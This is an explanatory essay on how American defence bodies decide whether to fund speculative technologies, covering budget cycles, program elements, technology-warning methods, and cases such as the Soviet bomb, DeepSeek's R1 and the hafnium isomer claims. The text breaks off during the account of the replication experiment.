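# How Defence Planners Decide When a Speculative Technology Deserves a Programme of Its Own

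## Who decides, on what calendar and with what money

Armed forces and intelligence services spend most of their money on people and equipment they already have. A small part goes to technologies that do not work yet, and a smaller part to speculative technologies, which have a proposed military use that nobody has demonstrated. The atomic bomb was speculative in 1939. Nanotechnology, code-breaking by quantum computer and artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people) have all been speculative at some point since. Each time, officials had to choose whether to ignore the idea, have someone follow it, pay for a little research, or give it a programme with its own manager and budget.

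That choice is partly a scientific judgement and partly an administrative one. A planner who is sure that an idea matters still needs an office with the authority to act, money that can legally be spent on it, and a place in a budget calendar that runs about two years ahead of the spending. The United States publishes more about this process than other countries do. Its defence ministry, the Pentagon, has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, so its papers use both that name and the older Department of Defense.

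### The deciding bodies

Each armed service has planning staffs that work out what equipment it will need. They can begin a study or assign an officer to follow a subject on their own authority, but they cannot create a budget line. In *Development Planning Today* (2014), the National Research Council's review of Air Force planning, the work that looked furthest ahead covered 10 to 20 years and came from two special studies under the service's chief scientist. One of them, *Technology Horizons*, projected how science would advance over ten years and what the United States and its adversaries could build with it in the next ten, then worked backwards to the research that would have to start immediately. The reviewers saw little sign that such long-range thinking reached the everyday planning staffs, whose briefings mostly concerned particular systems.

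The planners' own funding has been unstable. Until 1986 the Air Force paid for such work by taking money from unrelated approved programmes. Congress's auditors stopped that, and Congress restored a separate budget line. The line shrank in the early 1990s, had vanished by 2000, came back after a 2009 law on weapons buying, and by 2014 seemed to be shrinking again. This history covers only one service and stops twelve years ago, but it shows that planners who look beyond the budget still have to win a place in it for their own work.

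Research agencies have more freedom. The best known is DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which the Eisenhower administration founded in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. It hires programme managers for a few years at a time to run high-risk projects. Its director can start a project without first finding a service that wants the result, because Congress funds DARPA through broad budget lines and a new project usually fits within one. The Office of Naval Research and the services' laboratories can do much the same on a smaller scale, as can IARPA, DARPA's counterpart for the intelligence agencies.

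Other intelligence offices warn commanders about foreign or emerging technologies that may threaten their forces. These offices can open a file, ask collectors for information and circulate an assessment, but they cannot make a military service respond. Their money comes through a parallel intelligence budget, most of which is secret.

The defence secretary's office sits above all of these, setting priorities and settling disputes. It does this partly through a list of critical technology areas. In 2024 the list had 14 entries, and officials' slides in the Emerging Technologies Institute's *FY25 DoD S&T Budget Priorities* (2024) assigned them $16.8 billion of a $17.2 billion research request, or 98 per cent. That share probably exaggerates how hard it is for a technology outside the list to get money, because entries such as "advanced materials" can cover a great deal and an algorithm still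 in testing did the sorting. In November 2025 the under secretary for research and engineering announced a list of six: applied AI, biomanufacturing, contested logistics, quantum and battlefield information, directed energy, and hypersonics.

Congress makes the final decision, since the Pentagon may spend only what Congress appropriates. Congress can also act before the Pentagon does, when its committees add money for projects that the Pentagon did not include in its budget request.

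### The budget cycle and the five-year plan

The American fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is numbered by the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2029 begins in October 2028. For each fiscal year, the Pentagon runs a process called Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE). Robert McNamara introduced the original version as defence secretary in 1961. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the process, a cycle typically begins more than two years before the fiscal year it funds. The deputy secretary manages the whole process, and a different official leads each of the first three phases.

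In the *planning* phase, the under secretary for policy turns the president's and the secretary's strategy documents into the Defense Planning Guidance, a paper on where the services should invest and what to give up. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the senior military adviser, has a large influence on it.

*Programming* comes next. Each service and agency writes a Program Objective Memorandum, which sets out what it wants to fund over five years and describes the risks where it has left something short. The secretary's own analysts, in the Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, review these plans, and the secretary can order changes. This stage matters most for a new idea, because a service that wants to fund one must usually take the money from something else in its own plan.

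During *budgeting*, the services turn the first year of the plan into a detailed request. The comptroller, the department's chief financial officer, checks the sums and whether the services could spend the money within the year. The request normally goes to the White House budget office in December and to Congress in February. During *execution*, the year in which the money is spent, the secretary's staff and the services compare results with aims.

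Programming produces a five-year plan, the Future Years Defense Program (FYDP), which records money, personnel and forces. Under the rules described in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the FYDP, a plan that starts with fiscal 2029 will project money through fiscal 2033 and forces through fiscal 2036. Congress appropriates money for the first year only. The later years are intentions, which the department revises annually.

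The FYDP is made up of thousands of *program elements*, each with a code. In 0602386A, for instance, the first two digits stand for research and development, the next two for applied research, the next three for one particular effort (biotechnology for materials), and the letter for the Army. When people in the Pentagon say that an idea has "a line", they commonly mean that it has such a code. The plan has no column for 2045, so a weapon that might exist then can appear only as the research somebody proposes to do on it in the next five years.

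### The research categories and the science and technology total

The Pentagon sorts its research budget by how close the work is to use. The figures below, in billions of dollars, come from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the public list of research lines that accompanies the budget request. The fiscal 2026 column includes one-off money that Congress granted outside the annual bills.

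| Category | What it pays for | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | Study without a particular product in view | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Applied research | Work towards a recognised military need | 7.9 | 6.1 |
| Advanced technology development | Building and trying out early demonstrators | 17.5 | 17.4 |
| Advanced component development and prototypes | Prototypes in realistic conditions | 42.4 | 103.8 |
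| System development and demonstration | Engineering a system for production | 36.5 | 48.3 |
| Management support | Test ranges, studies, upkeep | 12.0 | 13.6 |
| Operational system development | Improving systems already fielded or approved | 69.0 | 132.8 |
| Software and digital pilot programmes | Software under one combined kind of funding | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Golden Dome missile defence fund | A separate account covering several kinds of spending | 21.1 | 17.5 |
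| Total | | 210.4 | 343.7 |

Officials call the first three categories science and technology, or S&T, and a speculative technology nearly always starts there. In its budget *Overview* (2026), the Department of War requests $25.7 billion for S&T in fiscal 2027, or 1.8 per cent of its total request of $1,450 billion. For fiscal 2026, Congress provided $27.8 billion for S&T, or 2.8 per cent of the department's $1,009.1 billion.

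That drop in share looks worse than it is, because the $1,450 billion includes $350 billion that depends on a special budget law. *Coons* (Beinart, 2026) reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel thinks Congress has run out of time to pass that law and expects the total to end up nearer $1 trillion. Excluding the $350 billion, half a billion of which is meant for S&T, the share is 2.3 per cent, compared with 2.1 per cent in the fiscal 2024 request and 2.0 per cent in the fiscal 2025 request.

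The division within S&T has changed more. Basic and applied research together fall by a fifth, from $10.3 billion to $8.2 billion, while advanced technology development hardly changes. Some of the fall comes from the end of the one-off money, but the two categories still lose 13 per cent when that money is excluded. The department attributes the overall S&T decrease partly to the one-off money, which let it start some work early, and partly to its decision to move $1.5 billion away from research that it judged to be underperforming or not specific to defence, a description that fits many ideas in their first years.

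Classified programmes account for $58.7 billion of the fiscal 2027 research request, about 17 per cent, so a technology with no line in the public budget may still have a classified one.

### The ladder of attention

An organisation can give a speculative technology one of five levels of attention. The costs in the table are examples from published budgets and slides, and actual costs vary widely.

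| Rung | What happens | Who can start it | An example of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | Nobody has the job of following the subject | Anyone, by doing nothing | None |
| Watching | A few analysts follow it, with no research money | A planning staff or an intelligence office | No published figure; mostly salaries |
| Seed project | A small, short contract tests whether the idea merits more | A research agency or laboratory with money in an existing line | $250,000 for a first Army small-business award and $2 million for a second, in slides from the Emerging Technologies Institute |
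| Dedicated programme | The effort has its own budget line, manager and goals | A service or the secretary's office, once Congress votes the money | $37.4 million in fiscal 2027 for the Army's two lines on biotechnology for materials, in the Department of War list |
| Programme of record | The multi-year plan includes an approved requirement and funds to buy and field equipment | No single body | $1.5 billion in fiscal 2027 for a nuclear cruise missile and $4.6 billion for the Sentinel ballistic missile, from the Department of War |

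The small-business figures are per award and the other sums are per year, so the comparison is rough, but each step up costs roughly ten times as much or more. The middle boundary is less clear at DARPA, which can give a project a manager, goals and tens of millions of dollars within a budget line that Congress has already funded. The Pentagon uses the top term, "program of record", loosely, and its budget overview also applies it to a fellowship scheme for military spouses. From here on, the term means equipment that somebody has committed to buy.

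A separate budget line gives a programme less security than it may seem to. The Army's biotechnology work had $55.8 million across three categories in fiscal 2025, including $10.3 million for demonstration and validation, but the demonstration and validation line is empty for fiscal 2026 and 2027. The Army also had an artificial intelligence and machine learning line in each of the three science and technology categories, worth $68.2 million in total in fiscal 2026. The fiscal 2027 request has no money for any of them. The work may well continue under other headings, since the department is asking for far more AI money elsewhere, but a manager whose programme depended on one of those lines had to find another line to fund it.

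Many dedicated programmes never become programmes of record. *Stuck in the Cul-de-Sac* (Haelig and Sheers, 2025) traces American spending since 2012 and finds that research and development money rose steadily while purchases stayed roughly flat, with many prototypes never reaching full production. It recommends spending more of the budget on equipment that is ready now. Its evidence concerns large, late-stage weapons such as hypersonic missiles and new aircraft, and S&T makes up only about 7 per cent of the fiscal 2027 research request. The findings are therefore a reason not to start big programmes too freely, but they have much less bearing on a $250,000 contract.

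### An idea raised in December 2026

An Air Force planner who becomes convinced in December 2026 that a technology deserves a dedicated programme has to aim for the fiscal 2029 budget. The fiscal 2028 budget is out of reach because the Pentagon normally sends its finished package to the White House that month.

The fiscal 2029 cycle has probably started as well, because cycles begin more than two years ahead. During 2027 the idea has to get into the Air Force's five-year plan and pass reviews by the secretary and then the comptroller. The package goes to the White House in December 2027 and to Congress in February 2028. If Congress passes the bill on time, the money becomes available on 1 October 2028, some 22 months after the planner first raised the idea, and no contractor will have worked on the programme before then.

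Twenty-two months is the shortest possible wait, and it has lately been longer because Congress has passed its annual bills late. When that happens, agencies live on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that holds spending at existing levels. The Department of Defense's *DOD PPBE Reform Implementation Plan* says these laws "prohibit new starts", so an effort that Congress has never funded must wait. In fiscal 2025 the armed forces spent a whole year under a continuing resolution, for the first time in their history according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The Department of Defense's *DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2026) dates the fiscal 2026 defence act to 3 February 2026, four months into the year it was meant to fund.

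Fiscal 2027 is following the same pattern. Williams (2026), in *Space Force braces for stalled progress amid lack of full funding*, reported that by September the Space Force had already put its new programmes on hold until December. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported that the current stopgap funding runs out on 11 December and that a Republican senator on the appropriations committee told reporters to expect another stopgap lasting into February or March.

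If fiscal 2029 goes as fiscal 2026 did, the planner will wait 26 months, until February 2029. A full year of stopgap funding would extend the wait to 34 months, until October 2029, unless lawmakers wrote in an exception. They sometimes do, and the same senator mentioned that possibility for the coming stopgap.

### Whether the reforms change the date

The Pentagon and Congress know that the cycle is slow. In March 2024, a commission created by Congress recommended that the department replace PPBE with a simpler system of three processes. According to the Department of War's *Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE) Reform* page, Congress then ordered a team to oversee implementation of the commission's recommendations. The Department of Defense's *FY 2026 President's Budget Activities and Proposals* (2025) later proposed more flexible spending, and the fiscal 2027 request contains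 further proposals.

The requests for 2027 would merge small budget lines into larger ones, let programmes pay for software from whichever account is convenient, and give officials two years instead of one to spend 5 per cent of the operating budget. Under a reformed requirements process, senior officers rank the forces' most pressing joint problems each year. A new board then directs money to those problems, including money from a reserve the department sets aside for them.

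None of this brings the October date forward. A new budget line still needs a place in a service's plan, then in the president's request, and then an act of Congress. Larger lines would help a little, since a new project fits more easily into a broad line than a narrow one. The ranked list may work against speculative ideas, because a technology nobody has demonstrated is rarely the best answer to a problem commanders have today.

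### Faster routes

The quickest of several ways to get money sooner is to spend from an existing budget line. The Army cut its average time to place a small-business contract from 250 days in fiscal 2020 to under 21 days in fiscal 2023, so a seed project can begin within weeks of the decision to fund it. Existing lines also usually keep running under a stopgap funding law. A request for $250,000 therefore follows a different calendar from a request for $40 million, and a sensible planner with a good idea in December 2026 would ask for the small sum at once and the large one for fiscal 2029.

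Reprogramming means moving money during the year from the purpose Congress approved to another. Officials can move up to $15 million in research accounts without prior approval, a limit the Department of War has asked Congress to raise to $25 million. Either amount would fund a small dedicated programme for a year. But the managers of another programme must be willing to give up the money, and Congress expects notice when it goes to a new start.

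Flexible funds help move technology that already works into use, so an idea as undeveloped as the atomic bomb was in 1939 would not qualify for them. The reserve for joint problems helps programmes cross from development into procurement. Another fund, APFIT, makes awards of $10 million to $50 million to companies whose products are ready for production. The Defense Innovation Unit, with a budget request of $956 million, looks for commercial technology that the forces can prototype and field rapidly.

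Congress can fund an idea sooner than the Pentagon's own budget process can. A member persuaded early in 2027 could add money to the fiscal 2028 bill while it was still in committee, and the funds would be available from October 2027, ten months after our planner's idea instead of 22. The sums can be large. The Army's slides from April 2024 show $1.7 billion in congressional additions alongside an S&T request of $2.6 billion. However, lawmakers have their own priorities, and a contractor in a member's district may count for as much as a sound argument. An addition also lasts only one year unless a service includes it in its plan.

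The one-off money of fiscal 2026 had the same weakness on a bigger scale. It gave S&T an extra $6.2 billion outside the normal process. Haelig and Sheers warned that programmes started with such money would probably stall or fail without a return to regular budgeting.

### Britain's reserved share

Britain has tried to protect some of this money from the yearly competition for funds. In March 2025 its government promised that the Ministry of Defence would spend at least 10 per cent of its equipment budget on novel technologies, and it set aside £400 million a year for a new body, UK Defence Innovation. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 assigned that body to bring in commercial technology and proposed a separate organisation for early-stage research. A fixed share keeps new work from being the first thing a service cuts, a protection the American system lacks. But it leaves open what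 counts as novel. The government's own examples were drones and AI-enabled equipment, and drones were already in daily use in Ukraine, so a ministry could meet the 10 per cent target without funding anything speculative.

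## Putting a technology on the watch list

Before a technology can compete for this money, somebody in the organisation has to notice it and write it down. The idea may come in a scientist's letter or a contractor's briefing, but the usual official route is a watch list of developments that might matter later, kept by intelligence analysts or laboratory staff. Adding an entry takes almost no effort, so these lists grow easily.

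The National Research Council's *Avoiding Surprise in an Era of Global Technology Advances* (2005) reprints a 2001 list from a CIA-sponsored study, in which outside experts ranked the technologies most likely to affect national security by 2015. Gene therapy, wireless communications and nanotechnology were in the top tier. Hypersonic aircraft were in the bottom tier, and directed energy was in a leftover group outside the tiers. Both fields are now among the Pentagon's six critical areas. Small drones were not on the 2001 list. The experts were looking only as far as 2015, so they may have been right about hypersonics. But an analyst could not have learned from their list what to look for next or what should change the ranking.

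### The five steps of the 2005 method

The Council's committee wanted to avoid producing another such list. Its client was the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, which had approached the Council in autumn 2003. The agency's Technology Warning Division had to warn as early as possible of developments that could undermine American military superiority, but it lacked the staff to study every candidate. The committee proposed that the division work through five steps.

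In the *focus* step, analysts decide which capabilities the American armed forces most need to keep. The committee took its candidates from *Joint Vision 2020*, a strategy paper the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2000. It tried the method on four areas: information superiority, air superiority, the ability to tell friends from enemies and neutrals, and battle readiness together with communications.

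To *identify* candidates, the analysts take an adversary's point of view and ask which evolving technologies could threaten one of those capabilities. They also list *observables*, events or traces that would suggest an adversary had adopted the technology. The committee concentrated on observables in open sources because commercial firms around the world were doing so much of the work.

In the *assess* step, the analysts rate each technology on three variables:

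- *Accessibility* is how hard it would be for an adversary to exploit the technology. At Level 1 it is on sale over the internet and takes little skill to use. At Level 2 it needs facilities or expertise costing from hundreds of dollars to a few hundred thousand. At Level 3 it needs millions or billions, which usually limits it to states.
- *Maturity* is, despite its name, largely a measure of what the agency knows about an adversary's intentions and progress. It has four labels, which the committee adapted from the DIA's own weather-forecasting vocabulary.
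- *Consequence* is the harm to American forces if an adversary used the technology, from a nuisance to the loss of a critical capability.

| Maturity label | When it applies | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Futures | Analysts see a possible threat but no sign that an adversary is pursuing it | They draw up a roadmap and a forecast, and choose observables |
| Watch | The committee set no condition | They monitor communications and publications worldwide for breakthroughs and new combinations |
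| Warning | Observables indicate that a prototype exists | Military leaders give it immediate attention |
| Alert | A known adversary has a working capability | Military leaders give it immediate attention |

Futures and Watch both belong on the "watching" rung of the ladder of attention. Watch has no stated condition, so an analyst has to judge when to move a technology there from Futures. A breakthrough or a clever combination of existing parts can also move a technology straight to Alert.

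In the next step, *prioritise*, the division decides how much effort each technology deserves. A high rating on a single variable can be enough to make a technology a priority. In the last step, *task*, the division asks other intelligence offices to collect the information it is missing, in terms specific enough for a collector who does not know the science. The answers go back into the assessment and may change a label. The committee left both steps for later work with the agency, so it never tested the part of the method that commits people and money.

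### Events instead of dates

The committee deliberately kept dates out of the labels because, it wrote, timelines that go with prediction are "almost invariably inaccurate". Analysts who could never agree on when a prototype will appear may still agree on whether one exists. An observable can also turn up earlier than forecast, and analysts who are watching for it can then correct the forecast.

Planners still need dates. The "Watch" label has no date, so an officer cannot use it alone to decide whether to ask for money in fiscal 2029. The committee did not avoid dates entirely, since the Futures label requires a forecast.

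The scheme is also built around threats. The committee only briefly considered which technologies the United States could exploit for itself, because the division's job was warning. Planners looking for such opportunities therefore need a different list. A technology that no hostile state or group is known to be pursuing stays at Futures, however fast American firms are developing it. Analysts might spend some time on it if its consequences were rated severe, but its maturity label would not bring it to a commander's attention.

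Consumer quadcopter drones show how the chart works. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a paper from the Hoover Institution at Stanford, describe how a cheap platform for aerial photography became a weapon in Ukraine. An analyst who filled in the committee's chart while these drones were still a hobby might have written this:

| Entry | Consumer quadcopter drones |
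|---|---|
| Technology | Cheap camera drones that troops could use to find targets, direct artillery or drop grenades |
| Observables | Armed groups buying them in bulk; online videos of drones releasing weights; home-made release mechanisms for sale |
| Accessibility | Level 1: on sale to anyone, and easy to fly |
| Maturity | Futures: armed use is only an idea |
| Consequence | Serious: small units gain precise air power, and American troops become harder to hide and protect |

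For a shop-bought drone, the maturity label would have been the least useful entry. The drone needs so little alteration that the first prototype and the first working weapon may be almost the same object, so a commander who waited for a Warning would have had little time to respond. The accessibility and consequence ratings were already reason to act. Atomic weapons, by contrast, are a Level 3 technology that takes years of mining, refining and construction before anyone can test a bomb.

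### How the Army and the Air Force scan today

Military laboratories call this kind of search *horizon scanning*. Defense One's *The Army Team That Is Trying to See, and Shape, the Future* (2020) describes Team Ignite, a group of scientists at the Army's modernisation headquarters, Army Futures Command. They forecast advances in fields such as electronics, AI and biotechnology to help the Army prepare for conflicts around 2040 to 2050.

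The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026) reviews the Army's early research, drawing on a committee's interviews with officials in early 2025. It identifies three main programmes. At Focused Excursions, which the Army Research Laboratory runs quarterly, scientists and soldiers play through questions about 2040 and beyond. The Futures Studies Program develops the Army's idea of how it will fight in 2040, usually at the secret level. The Mad Scientist Initiative gathers ideas from universities, think tanks, laboratories and companies, and publishes them in a blog and a podcast.

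The reviewers found no substantive evidence that Focused Excursions, Futures Studies or Mad Scientist was connected to the Army's research organisation. Senior commanders and the Army's concept writers usually set the questions for Focused Excursions, and outsiders could not attend. Most scientists could not easily get the Futures Studies reports. Mad Scientist did bring in outsiders, but it had very few staff and no way to turn its ideas into projects.

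Few people decide what the laboratories take up. The Army Research Laboratory carries out about 90 per cent of the Army's early-stage research. Its deputy director told the reviewers that the laboratory's board of directors is mainly responsible for horizon scanning and for decisions to drop or redirect a field of expertise. The board has five members, according to the National Academies. A group that small can decide quickly, but the reviewers worried that without regular input from the futures programmes it would seldom look beyond possibilities it already knew. They did not identify a technology that the board had missed.

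The laboratory's main goal, to get early research to soldiers as fast as possible, has the same effect. To see what this might leave out, the reviewers wrote fictional scenarios and compared them with the laboratory's ten main research programmes. The programmes covered the foreseeable threats well, but the reviewers listed 14 scenarios that deserved more scanning because they went beyond present assumptions. The reviewers both wrote the scenarios and judged the coverage, so their finding that foreseeable threats were well covered is only mildly reassuring.

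The Air Force and the Army both use parts of a three-horizon model that the consultancy McKinsey devised for companies. The model's second horizon runs from two to five years ahead and its third from five to fifteen. In 2014, reviewers found a similar gap between the Air Force's futures work and its everyday planning. The National Academies recommended that the Army keep a shared record of ideas that leaders would see early in the budget cycle. The Army already had orders to merge the two commands that housed the three programmes, and the reviewers thought the merger was a good moment to connect the programmes.

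### The Soviet bomb of August 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and later accounts disagree about how far off American intelligence was in predicting the date. Langan Riekhof and Lin put the error at five years or more. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* puts it at nearly three years. Burr (2009), in a collection of declassified papers for the National Security Archive, quotes the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, telling Congress that the error was only a few months.

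The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a short memorandum to President Truman dated 6 July, gives mid-1950 as the earliest date at which a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable. The test came about ten months before the earliest date and three years and ten months before the probable one. Hillenkoetter was choosing the more favourable comparison. Langan Riekhof and Lin cite the five-year figure, but the memorandum does not support it. The ten-month error is arguably the worse one, because the analysts had treated a bomb before mid-1950 as not even remotely possible.

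In *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, the CIA historian Steury (2005) traces the mistake largely to uranium. The analysts had little information from inside the Soviet Union, so they based their estimates on its supply of ore. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the country had no rich deposits, and Western export controls were supposed to deny it equipment. The analysts then used the American project to estimate how long the remaining work would take. In October 1946, they first estimated that the Soviets would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. Over the next three years they increasingly favoured 1953, which made their estimates more precise but less accurate.

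The analysts had better evidence. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a factory at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, had begun making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. By mid-January the factory was shipping 30 tons a month, enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal. The United States made only three to five tons of such calcium a year. Shipping papers later showed that the calcium was going to a Soviet uranium plant. In June 1947 the analysts noted that the shipments implied two large reactors, but they then decided that the programme could not be that big because their figures for Soviet ore were too low to support it.

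Calcium shipments were the kind of observable the 2005 committee had in mind. If the analysts had agreed beforehand that such shipments would change their estimate, they would have found the shipments harder to explain away. The maturity labels would have helped less, because the first full prototype of an atomic bomb is the one that explodes in the test. An analyst who followed the definitions strictly might have kept the Soviet project at Watch until the day of the test.

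The responsible CIA office also had little attention to spare for the Soviet bomb. Steury counts about 80 formal estimates by the office between 1946 and 1949, none devoted to the bomb, although the office's specialists did issue shorter reports on it. The office was busy with the Berlin blockade and the possibility that communists would win an election in Italy.

The Air Force, meanwhile, had prepared to detect a test whenever it happened. In September 1947 General Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, gave the air arm the job of detecting foreign nuclear tests. According to Burr, a provisional network was operating by spring 1949, more than a year before the CIA's earliest date. On 3 September a weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive debris. This was the network's 112th alert, and natural events had caused the other 111. The network could detect only a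 bomb that already existed, but it worked even though the forecast was wrong. On 20 September, while the debris was being analysed, the CIA office produced another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date.

### DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that Langan Riekhof and Lin call a strategic shock to American policymakers, who had assumed that China could not produce globally competitive AI at scale. Most AI researchers were not shocked, because the progress had been visible in Chinese papers, patents and commercial activity as it happened. By their account, officials missed this progress because they spoke too rarely with the people in universities and companies who were following it.

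Langan Riekhof and Lin also blame outside observers' assumption that better AI needed better chips. American export controls had restricted China's access to the most advanced chips, but Chinese engineers wrote software closely tailored to the chips they could get. This technique was decades old and had gone out of favour while computing power was getting cheaper every year.

Analysts in the 1940s made a similar mistake about ore. They thought that export controls and a shortage of rich uranium ore would determine how fast the Soviets progressed, but Soviet engineers used poorer ore, some of it from deposits in the Urals that Western analysts did not know about. Both errors concern what the 2005 method calls accessibility. An analyst who rates a technology as out of a rival's reach because one input is scarce should also write down how the rival might manage without it, and look for signs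 that it is doing so.

The evidence on DeepSeek is thinner than the evidence on the Soviet bomb. Langan Riekhof and Lin discuss it in a single text box, do not name any official who was taken by surprise, and do not show what anyone would have done with earlier notice. They make a good case that the information was public, but a weaker one about why it did not reach policymakers.

Their diagnosis fits a long-standing complaint. The National Research Council committee's first recommendation in 2005 was that the DIA's warning staff build a lasting relationship with scientists in industry and universities. At a 2009 symposium, recorded in the National Academies' *Avoiding Technology Surprise for Tomorrow's Warfighter*, participants said that companies and universities generally did not pass on news of threatening developments, and that the number of scientific intelligence analysts with postgraduate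 degrees in science or technology had fallen by a factor of five in recent decades.

### Failures to see and failures to act

Langan Riekhof and Lin define a strategic technological surprise as a development that unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic field and so requires a major response. The surprise may be the discovery, its timing, an unforeseen use or how fast it spreads. It may also come from slow side effects, or from several technologies acting together. For example, the timing of the Soviet bomb was a surprise, as was the use of quadcopters as weapons. The person surprised is always a decision maker, so a reviewer can ask how close the warning came to reaching them.

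In 1949 the warning stopped with the analysts, who had the Bitterfeld evidence but discounted it. Truman received no warning, and the memorandum to him even reported that Soviet leaders had been disturbed by their own project's lack of progress. In 2025 the warning stopped between the researchers and the government. Both were failures to see the danger. Before COVID-19, by contrast, leaders had received numerous warnings of a global pandemic but, Langan Riekhof and Lin write, were occupied with current events and did not focus on a danger that seemed improbable. Better scanning would not have fixed that failure to act.

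Decision makers may disregard a warning because it comes too early, seems unlikely, or does not suit their agenda. The armed forces are especially likely to disregard early warnings. At the 2009 symposium, representatives of the military commands said that assessments looking 20 years ahead were too uncertain to be of much value to them. Those who produced the assessments said that they devoted most of their resources to the next five years. The DIA had asked for the earliest possible warning, the kind commanders were least inclined to use.

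Langan Riekhof and Lin therefore recommend that reviews of a surprise examine the decision makers as well as the analysts. Reviewers would ask why leaders did not heed the warnings, why they had no contingency plans and what harm their inaction caused. Otherwise, leaders can blame poor warning for their own failure to prepare. The paper also proposes a permanent devil's advocate on the policy side, who would argue for preparing for events that seem improbable.

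Such reviews would have their own bias, because they start from surprises that happened and leave out the many warnings that came to nothing. Officials who expect to be judged this way have a reason to act on too many warnings. Langan Riekhof and Lin themselves point out that a good number of heralded breakthroughs fail independent testing, and give cold fusion as a case in which the scientific consensus went against the claim. Reviewers who counted only ignored warnings would find nothing to criticise in an agency that had spent heavily on cold fusion.

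## Testing whether the claim is sound

To avoid spending heavily on a claim like cold fusion, an agency has to find out early and cheaply whether the claim is physically possible. The officials who decide are seldom specialists in the field, and the specialists who bring them the idea usually want money for it. Officials can therefore ask a panel of outside scientists, have a second laboratory repeat the experiment, or put a standard set of questions to the proposer. The Pentagon had all three options between 1999 and 2004, when it considered a bomb made from an unusual form of the metal hafnium. DARPA funded the work even though the outside scientists advised against it and the second laboratory found no effect.

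### Panels of outside scientists

The best-known panel is JASON, a group of about 70 scientists that has advised the government since 1959. A government office brings a question and pays for a study, and the members hear briefings and write a report. According to *Scary Things Come in Small Packages* (Weinberger, 2004), existing members choose the new ones, so an official who dislikes the panel's conclusions cannot appoint friendlier members. JASON has studied the bombing of Vietnamese supply lines, nuclear testing and, in 2017, AI.

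An official can stop paying for JASON's advice, though. DARPA ended its long sponsorship of the group in 2002. In March 2019 the Pentagon cancelled the competition for JASON's next contract two days before the old one ran out, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported. Congress then ordered the department to keep using JASON. The department requested no money for it, so the House added $3 million, according to FAS's *JASON Abides*. In May 2026 officials were again looking for an organisation to manage the group, according to a Pentagon notice copied in HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*. The new contract would follow one that expired in August.

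The Defense Science Board was part of the Pentagon, which appointed its members. In January 2026 the defence secretary merged it with another board into a Science, Technology and Innovation Board, which the War Department (2026) said would bring "speed and clarity". The National Academies assemble a new committee for each study and usually publish the result, but they are slow. Their 2005 warning method came more than a year after the request. The Pentagon also funds a research centre, the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), whose full-time staff it can ask for a longer review of the scientific literature.

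### The energy in a hafnium isomer

A *nuclear isomer* is an atomic nucleus that has absorbed extra energy and keeps it for an unusually long time. One isomer of hafnium-178 has a half-life of 31 years, the time it takes for half the nuclei in a sample to decay. It decays slowly because returning to its normal state requires a large change in the orientation of its spin, and such changes are very rare. Each nucleus releases 2.45 million electronvolts when it decays, mostly as gamma rays, while a molecule of dynamite stores about one electronvolt.

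Published comparisons of the isomer with TNT vary widely. DARPA's budget papers put its energy per gram at 10,000 times that of TNT, and Weinberger put it at up to 50,000 times. *Testing the Physics of Nuclear Isomers* (Hazi, 2006), a report from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, gave a figure of more than 200,000 times. Multiplying the energy stored in one nucleus by the number of nuclei in a gram gives about 1.3 billion joules for the pure isomer, or about 300,000 times the energy of TNT. The dispute was over whether anyone could release the stored energy all at once, not over the stored energy itself.

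In the summer of 1998 Carl Collins, a physicist at the University of Texas at Dallas, put less than a microgram of the hafnium isomer on an upturned foam coffee cup and aimed a second-hand dental X-ray machine at it. In January 1999 his group reported in *Physical Review Letters* that they had detected a few per cent more gamma rays at two particular energies. They concluded that the X-rays were triggering the nuclei to decay early. Laser Focus World's *X-rays trigger gamma rays from hafnium isomer* (1999) described a 60-fold gain, because an X-ray photon of 40,000 electronvolts appeared to release 2.5 million. That calculation left out the photons that hit the target without triggering a decay.

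The evidence was weak. Physics Today's *Conflicting Results on a Long-Lived Nuclear Isomer of Hafnium Have Wider Implications* (2004) puts the excess at less than three standard deviations above background. Chance alone produces an excess of three standard deviations about once in 700 measurements, and a gamma-ray spectrum has many lines where one could appear. Peter Zimmerman, a nuclear physicist soon to be chief scientist of the government's arms control agency, saw almost as many lines weaken as strengthen. Within weeks, physicists sent the journal three comments pointing out that the nuclei would have to absorb X-rays about a million times more readily than theory allowed, though they left open a small chance that the atom's electrons were somehow helping.

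### Repeating the experiment

John Becker of Livermore assembled a team from three national laboratories to repeat the test at Argonne with an X-ray source about 100,000 times as intense as Collins's. If the effect was real, the signal should have grown in proportion. Ahmad, Banar and colleagues (2001) reported seeing no induced decay.

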